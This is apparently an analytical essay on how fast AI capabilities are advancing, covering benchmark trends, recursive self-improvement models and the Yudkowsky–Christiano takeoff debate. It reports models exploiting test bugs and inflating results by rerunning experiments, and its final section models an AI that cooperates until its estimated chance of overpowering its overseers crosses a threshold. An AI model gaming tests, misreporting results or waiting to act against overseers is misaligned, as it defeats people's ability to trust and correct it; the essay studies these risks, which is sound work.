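AI progress seems to have both jumped and sped up in 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. There was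 a one-off jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

In Epoch's published trend lines, the reasoning line started 4.7 points above the older one in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6.4 points a year. By June 2026 the best model was nearly 19 points above where the old line would have been, or about three years ahead. Only a quarter of that lead came from the jump. The rest built up gradually because the new line rose by 14 points a year.

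The date of the bend is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data well, and they give very different forecasts. The choice of curve can also change how large a jump appears. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or straight-line trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

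There may have been a second bend in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but Epoch's public scores also suggest a speedup. The top score among Anthropic's released models rose by 13 to 14 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The second figure depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5, which belonged to a new and stronger class.

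### Tests that went from failure to success in months

Scores on single benchmarks have moved far more abruptly than the index. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. At launch, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his reviews of the models.

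Scores also rose on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Steady progress can produce such a rise. Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of the index *c*:

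$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - c_0)}}$$

A model with an index of *c₀* gets half the problems right, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. For Tier 4, *c₀* = 156 and *k* = 0.37 fit the published results fairly well. Those results include the scores between launch and saturation in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and Astra's index score in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

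| Model | Index | Score from the curve | Actual Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | 147.5 | 4% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 10% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 73% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% | 97.6% |

On this curve, a model that gains 14 index points a year takes about nine months to go from 0.1% to 5%, and few people would notice. It later goes from 10% to 90% in ten months. At the slower pace before reasoning models, this would have taken 22 months, so the acceleration in 2024 also made scores on individual tests rise faster.

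The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has two free parameters, the first score comes from the original problem set, and the index itself includes hard mathematics tests. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge, because only its first and last scores are known here, and an S-curve can fit any two rising scores. Still, its rise from 1% to 79% while the best index score rose from about 159 to 173 implies a *k* of a little over 0.4, hardly steeper than for Tier 4. The test setup also affects scores a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

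In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities" that were absent in small language models but present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness often came from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer takes ten steps that must all be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. The sharp rise is still real, since in some jobs an answer with one wrong step is useless.

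### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a recent jump in a dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

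Mythos Preview's general ability was less unusual. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index put the model above trend, but with large error bars. The summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the slope had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index in June, when the trend predicted 162. Even if Mythos Preview had matched that score in April, it would have been less than three months ahead of trend. METR tested the next model, Mythos 5, in June 2026 and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", although METR's tasks were too easy to show the model's upper limit.

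Seven months is far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But that standard suits technologies that people had been improving for centuries. At the recent rate, ten years of progress on Epoch's index would be 140 points, about three times the total gain since GPT-4, so almost no AI advance could qualify.

For crunch time, it makes more sense to compare a jump with the time AI would otherwise take to pass through the dangerous range. A seven-month jump changes little if that would take ten years, but removes more than half the time if it would take one. Mythos Preview was a small discontinuity in one skill, during a period when general ability stayed close to its trend. AI Impacts found the same pattern in ships and guns, where single features jumped more often than overall performance. Smooth overall progress is little reassurance if the skill that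 jumps is the dangerous one.

A less noticed but possibly larger jump is in how hard a problem models can solve without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's limit at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was roughly three years ahead of that forecast, though the estimate of its time horizon is imprecise because it solved nearly everything in the test suite. Results from later models would show whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

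### Smooth progress still surprised people

Smooth progress can still be hard to predict. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

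Part of that miss comes from how steep the S-curve is. On Tier 4, only about eight months of progress separate a score of 32% from one of 94%, so a moderate error about timing becomes a very large error about the score. It is also hard to know which trend to extend. A line fitted to the index up to mid-2024 would have predicted a score of about 144 in June 2026, when the best model scored over 162.

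People who noticed the bend still had to guess whether it would last. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer scale it up as quickly. No slowdown had appeared by November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update that month added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

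The argument that continuous progress will give people time to prepare depends on forecasters spotting a bend in the trend soon after it happens. Epoch published its detailed analysis of the 2024 bend in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models, so a year-long crunch time that started at the bend would already have ended.

### Beyond human level

Chess gives some reason to think that nothing special happens when AI passes the best humans. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the most noticeable jump in chess programs' performance came a decade later. Chess programs don't help design their successors, though, so they can't show what happens once AI does most AI research.

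The record also mostly covers work that a computer can check. Companies can train models on such work more easily, and progress elsewhere may be slower or less regular. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

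Even for checkable work, the existing measures are reaching their limits. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers results above that length unreliable. New tasks can extend the scale, as METR's latest ones do, but someone has to time people on them or guess how long people would need. Human time can't be used to measure work that no human can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

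Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At the doubling time since 2023, the lowest and highest figures are about 20 months of progress apart, so a jump equal to a year of progress could have happened without showing up clearly on METR's chart.

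## Whether AI that does AI research would compress the window

The most detailed argument for a short window is that AI will take over the work of improving AI, and progress will speed up smoothly, without a jump, until several years of it fit into months. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965, arguing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, as Cunningham (2026) recounts in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

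Later writers have replaced Good's certainty with conditions. They have also separated out the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data without needing more chips. The argument for it has three premises:

1. AI comes to do all or nearly all AI research.
2. More research effort makes algorithms improve faster.
3. Each improvement adds more to research effort than it adds to the difficulty of finding the next one.

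If all three are true, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips until it nears the limits of what software can do. If only the first two are true, progress speeds up at first and then gradually slows down.

### The feedback condition

The third premise has an exact form, which comes from the economics of research. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be research effort. A standard model gives the growth rate of software as

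$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}\,S^{-\lambda/r}$$

The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The last factor makes progress harder as software improves, since researchers find the easy ideas first. The returns parameter *r* sets how much harder progress becomes. In steady growth, software doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort.

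While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software also raises effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. If doubling *S* doubles *L*, the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\lambda(1-1/r)}$$

When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so software grows faster the better it gets. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady, and when *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

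An invented example shows how much this matters. Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, according to one estimate used by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that pace it doubles about every seven and a half months. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling to one month, and *λ* is 1:

| Returns *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | First ten doublings |
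|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.2 months | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Recent pace, no automation | the same | 23 months | about 6.3 years |

The *r* = 1 threshold, which people often treat as the line between an explosion and no explosion, matters much less over a few doublings than over many. If the important decisions all come up within three doublings, the window shrinks from almost two years to about four months even when *r* is 0.7. Over ten doublings, the value of *r* determines whether the window lasts months or years.

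Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model with four uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and *r*. Their central estimate for *r* is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, which came from both software and computing power, but the gains in the model come only from software. If companies also kept adding chips, progress would be faster.

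Davidson and Houlden illustrate how large such gains could be with Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what a million-fold increase would mean. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their range for *r* includes values at which the process would soon fizzle out.

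### How the AI Futures Project simulates takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, simulates the same feedback in more detail. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs in small time steps. In each step, AI speeds up coding, which lets a company run more experiments, up to a limit set by its computing power. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The number of experiments and the quality of research taste determine how fast software improves, after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. Better software and larger training runs then produce AI with better coding ability and research taste for the next step.

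The simulation outputs the dates when AI can do all of a company's coding, when it can replace the company's researchers, and when it becomes superintelligent. The length of takeoff is the gap between two of these dates. Because the inputs are uncertain, forecasters run the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from probability distributions, which gives a spread of takeoff lengths.

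Once AI has automated coding, the result depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. If it improves fast enough, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating, without more computing power. Until 2026, modellers had to set this rate of improvement by expert judgment.

### Forecasts of its length

Forecasters start and stop the clock at different events, so their figures can't be compared directly:

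- **Davidson in 2023, for the whole economy.** The three years he predicted for going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks were his median. He gave about 25% to less than a year and 80% to less than ten.
- **Davidson in 2023, for AI research.** The clock runs from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research. He gave about 10% to less than a year, 30% to less than three years and 70% to less than ten.
- **Cotra in 2025.** The clock runs from AI automating AI research to superintelligence. Her default is about 12 months, if nobody slows development on purpose.
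- **Greenblatt.** He forecasts a speed instead of a length. His median is that full automation would make progress roughly 20 times as fast, and at his 25th percentile it would barely speed up at all.

Davidson's two forecasts describe the same takeoff. He expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so measuring from the automation of AI research gives an earlier start and a longer duration. Both forecasts, now mainly of historical interest, assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100 and used a high estimate of the computation needed to train it. With an estimate 100,000 times lower, he would have put a 70% probability on the first transition taking less than three years.

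Greenblatt's estimates cover too wide a range for a single figure to summarize. Five years of progress at the old pace would take three months with a 20-fold speed-up, but nearly five years at his 25th percentile. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters about a more modest possibility, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. But both groups have tended to underestimate AI progress since then.

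### How much AI research AI can do

The first premise is already partly true. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. But these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes.

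*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a part of research that coding benchmarks miss. The researchers gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret their results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code every time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

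Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching equivalent scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Efficiency by this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The quality of the final results, by contrast, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because the last improvements in an attempt take far more computing time than the first ones, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in time. Efficiency is more relevant to the software argument because it works like having extra chips for experiments.

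Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. They found none that used a component missing from the published literature, but the human submissions contained no such inventions either. The problems could apparently be solved well by combining and adapting known methods, so they can't show whether AI can invent new ones.

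*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch excluded improvements from re-running nearly identical experiments and adjusted for slower training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods.

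Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating near-identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. In their transcripts, they acknowledged that this would inflate the numbers. If people have to check every result, they lose some of the time saved.

Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still couldn't match it. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the original paper, so carrying out an idea was a bottleneck as well as finding one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

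Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents even more freedom. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow problems with answers that are easy to check, while much real research is broader and harder to check.

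AI systems also still have difficulty choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. This is an imperfect test, because an original proposal would also score badly.

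AI generally does well when a problem is already defined and a score comes back quickly, and much worse when it has to find the problem or judge the answer itself. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar effect in their own test. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of both models fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The tests of invention and open-ended research are also very small, covering one method and two papers.

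### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Tasks that resist automation could hold up all the others. Suppose AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the work has to be done in sequence, research as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, research becomes twice as fast when that share is 50%, five times as fast at 80% and 20 times as fast at 95%. Greenblatt's median therefore requires nearly all of the work to speed up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. If there were exactly sixty and each took equally long, three tasks that AI couldn't speed up would limit the overall speed-up to 20-fold.

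Companies can work around some of these limits by moving people onto the remaining tasks or by changing their methods to require fewer of those tasks. AI also keeps improving, and Cunningham and colleagues note that Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

The formula also shows how steady automation could produce a change that looks sudden. Raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 65% speeds up research by a factor of less than 1.5, while raising it by the same amount from 80% to 95% speeds it up by a factor of four. People tracking that share would see a smooth trend, even though most of the speed-up came near the end.

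### Whether experiments would hold research back

More research effort may not help much if the researchers have to wait for chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and the rest to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips could think of many more experiments than it could run.

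Past data don't easily show how serious this would be. Research staff and computing power have both grown roughly threefold a year, so it is hard to tell how far one could replace the other. An attempt to estimate this from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive.

The main reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* measured this. An AI that learns as much from one experiment as people learn from two has in effect doubled its supply of chips. But the test ran one experiment at a time on one chip, while a large company runs many in parallel, and nobody has measured how well the result carries over to that setting.

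Another limit concerns the algorithms themselves. Some improvements pay off only in very large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the computing power used in training and *C* the resulting capability, with

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the developer gets more chips, however much the algorithms improve. One study they cite found progress of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests a milder version of this effect. But developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were making their training runs larger. With a fixed number of chips, they would have looked for other methods.

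Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that software improvements can produce much of AI progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates had typically been too high. This weakens the claim that better algorithms need ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the worry about having enough of it for experiments remains.

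### Whether each gain pays for the next

The simple formula assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with quantities that companies could measure. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The second factor is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They estimate from past growth that *r* is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the third factor is about 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15%.

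They compare this with what AI companies have reported. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic said that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of a similar period. That estimate was probably too high, but even if it was right, productivity rose by only about 9% per point, which would make the feedback just over half as strong as needed.

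This is the best available estimate, but it rests on very little evidence. 9% would be enough if *r* were 1.8 instead of 1, and 1.8 is well inside Davidson and Houlden's range. The estimate is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 would fit a strengthening loop, but the speed-up could have other causes. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two members of the same team write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

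*TasteVal* adds to the case for acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn find that efficiency at experiments doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with about 8 points in Kokotajlo's settings for the *AI Futures Model*. With their figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone sustains the acceleration rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because the calculations assume the trend continues and the untested parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The results from open-ended research make the second assumption doubtful.

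They also put their result into the economists' model. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the feedback sustains itself across most of the plausible range of the model's remaining unknown. If a third of the money still goes to people, the feedback sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So the answer depends on whether automation is complete, which is also the least certain part of the first premise.

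Diminishing returns could still end an acceleration after it begins. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. In January 2026 an AI system made one piece of low-level code over 15% faster than the best human version, using a strategy that experts called similar to the best human ones but better executed. By contrast, the human researchers who developed the training method Muon used original research to cut the time of a well-known training benchmark by 21%. The gains are similar in size, but a method like Muon may make further improvements possible, whereas AI could quickly use up the shallow ones.

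Uneven progress could have the same effect. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the process that AI can't improve uses nearly all the computing power. An economist interested in long-run growth might see a spurt as a failure, but it could be enough to create a crunch time if AI passed through the dangerous range before the spurt ended.

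### Chips, robots and factories

Even perfect software runs on chips that people have to make. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops in addition to the software loop. In one, AI improves chip design, and in the other, it expands chip production. Both need factories, machine tools and raw materials, so they should start later and run more slowly than the software loop.

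This objection limits how far a software explosion could go, but it doesn't prevent one from starting, since the first gains come from using existing chips better. Cotra also expects the physical delay to be short. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she predicts that AI will start to beat the best human experts at any remote task in the early 2030s. Within another year or two, that AI might control enough robots to build and run the factories that make its chips, at first with help from human workers.

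How much physical industry lengthens the window depends on where the window ends. If it ends when people lose the ability to control AI, software and existing chips might be enough to reach that point. If it ends when AI has transformed manufacturing, then construction and local politics matter too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

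### What Cotra's twelve months would have to contain

Twelve months would be just long enough for Cotra's plan to turn AI labour towards protective work.

But acceleration makes those months less useful than the total suggests. In the invented example with *r* = 1.2, the first five doublings take about four months and the next five take just over two. The AIs that could help most with safety would therefore arrive when the least time was left to use them. A slower process, with *r* below 1, would leave more of the time for using the most capable systems.

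The plan also depends on AIs being good at safety research, which may be its weakest point. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They kept only 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed only 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Companies can train AI to improve algorithms by scoring each attempt, but nobody can yet score most proposals for making a future system safe. If that remains true, automated research would shorten the window without providing the help that Cotra is counting on.

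## Whether smooth capability growth can cross a sharp line in danger

Automated research would shorten the window by speeding up progress. Important decisions could also bunch together even if progress stayed at a constant speed, if danger doesn't rise in proportion to capability. AI might improve steadily for years while people could still stop any system that misbehaved, then within a few weeks become capable enough that they no longer could.

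### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky argued for a line of this kind in 2021, in reply to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepts that a slightly weaker AI will come before a dangerous one, but denies that its effects will be only slightly weaker. His case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A small change in how a mind works can add a great deal to what it can do. Chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world.
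2. A process that feeds on itself has a break-even point. A nuclear pile slightly below that point fizzles out, and one slightly above it keeps growing.
3. An AI whose goals conflict with people's has reason to behave well while an attempt to act against them would probably fail. That reason disappears once success becomes likely.
4. The last AI before a dangerous one may therefore do little that anyone notices, even if it is nearly as capable.

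Any one of the three premises could produce a sharp line without the others. Yudkowsky offers the examples as cases in which nearly all of a technology produced almost none of its effects. He points out that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano expects AI's effects to follow its capability much more closely, in military power as well as in the economy. He also argues that investors would have a strong reason to build a slightly weaker AI first. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world, and earn enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes both that the earlier investors could control what they built and that regulators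 would let them sell it.

Christiano's smooth path could be short. He expects AI to make AI research as a whole twice as fast at some point. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after it three. If each interval is half the last, all the doublings after the first take no more than a year in total. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

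The two also disagreed about Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful, and predicted a series of gradually less bad coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He was right about the assistants, which improved over many releases and now write much of the code at leading AI companies. This is good evidence that usefulness rises smoothly, but weaker evidence that danger does.

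### The nuclear pile

In a nuclear pile, such as the stack of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the size of each generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. After *n* generations, each original neutron has become *kⁿ* neutrons. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001:

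| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

The gap is too small to notice after ten generations but enormous after 10,000. AI that improves AI has the same kind of break-even point. As with the software doublings discussed earlier, this point matters little over a few rounds of improvement, but it becomes a sharp line if AI can go through thousands of quick rounds.

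Real piles also show measurable signs before they become self-sustaining. With a steady source of neutrons, the neutron level in a pile below break-even settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the level of the source, which is 10 times at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi's team watched this multiple rise as they added layers, and worked out in advance when the pile would sustain itself. As Yudkowsky notes, an almost critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one, but its builders knew where the threshold was.

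Just above the line, the reaction still grows slowly. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium come out seconds or more after the atom splits. Until *k* reaches about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so at 1.001 its power takes tens of seconds to double, and the operators have time to push in a control rod. The time that experiments and training runs take similarly limits the speed of AI research, but nobody can calculate when it would stop doing so. The pile shows that a smooth change can cross a sharp line, but whether the crossing is also a surprise or a disaster depends on how well people understand the process.

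### Chimps and humans

Evolution turned an ape into a human by adding relatively few genes. The resulting brain was selected for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but it also let humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that some small changes to a mind produce many new abilities at once, and that AI developers could find such a change by accident.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long the transition would last by comparing AI with evolution. Humans and chimps split from their common ancestor about 7 million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though Alexander calls the comparison very forced. He also notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimps and again from chimps to humans,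 yet only the second step produced an animal that could take over the world.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that for most of evolutionary history a little more skill at science or technology would have helped very little. A simple change that improved those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander's analogy is a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally creates one, but only because it had neglected something so obvious. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and will pick up such improvements early.

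This answer requires only that companies select for something different from what evolution selects for, not that they optimise better, as a comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out. Culture does little for an animal's immediate fitness but a lot for its usefulness. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* disputes the answer, partly for leaving "progress" loosely defined, and concludes that evolution is still weak evidence for abrupt or very rapid change.

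Christiano's argument is persuasive about usefulness but less reassuring about danger. He says himself that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Companies select AI for usefulness, and hardly anyone selects it for the ability to overpower people, so that ability could change rapidly, like tool use in apes. Companies will steadily improve planning, persuasion and programming, which are useful as well as dangerous, but this only partly protects against a sudden jump in danger. Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in exploiting software flaws shows that one dangerous skill can still move ahead of the rest.

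People with modern bodies lived for roughly 300,000 years, mostly as hunter-gatherers, before anyone built a nuclear plant. Accumulated culture brought about the later changes that their brains had made possible. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that culture, so it wouldn't have to wait as long. For the same reason, AI, unlike chimps, was already useful when it was far below human level in most respects. The human example shows that abilities can arrive together, but it's a poor guide to how quickly AI would cross such a line.

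### An AI that waits

The premise about motives needs no jump in ability at all. Suppose an AI would gain *G* by successfully acting against the people in charge of it and lose *L* by failing, compared with continuing to cooperate. If it weighs these up, it acts only when its chance of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

An AI that would lose nine times as much from failure as it would gain from success waits until it estimates its chance of success, *p*, at 90%. If it would lose only a quarter as much as it would gain, it waits only until *p* reaches 20%. In both cases, *p* can rise slowly for years without changing the AI's behaviour, which then changes abruptly when *p* reaches the threshold.

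The AI's expectations about later models also matter. If it expects a successor with different goals to replace it, it may take a poor chance now because it won't get a better one, and people would then see a failed attempt. If it would be just as satisfied if its successor succeeded instead, it can wait.

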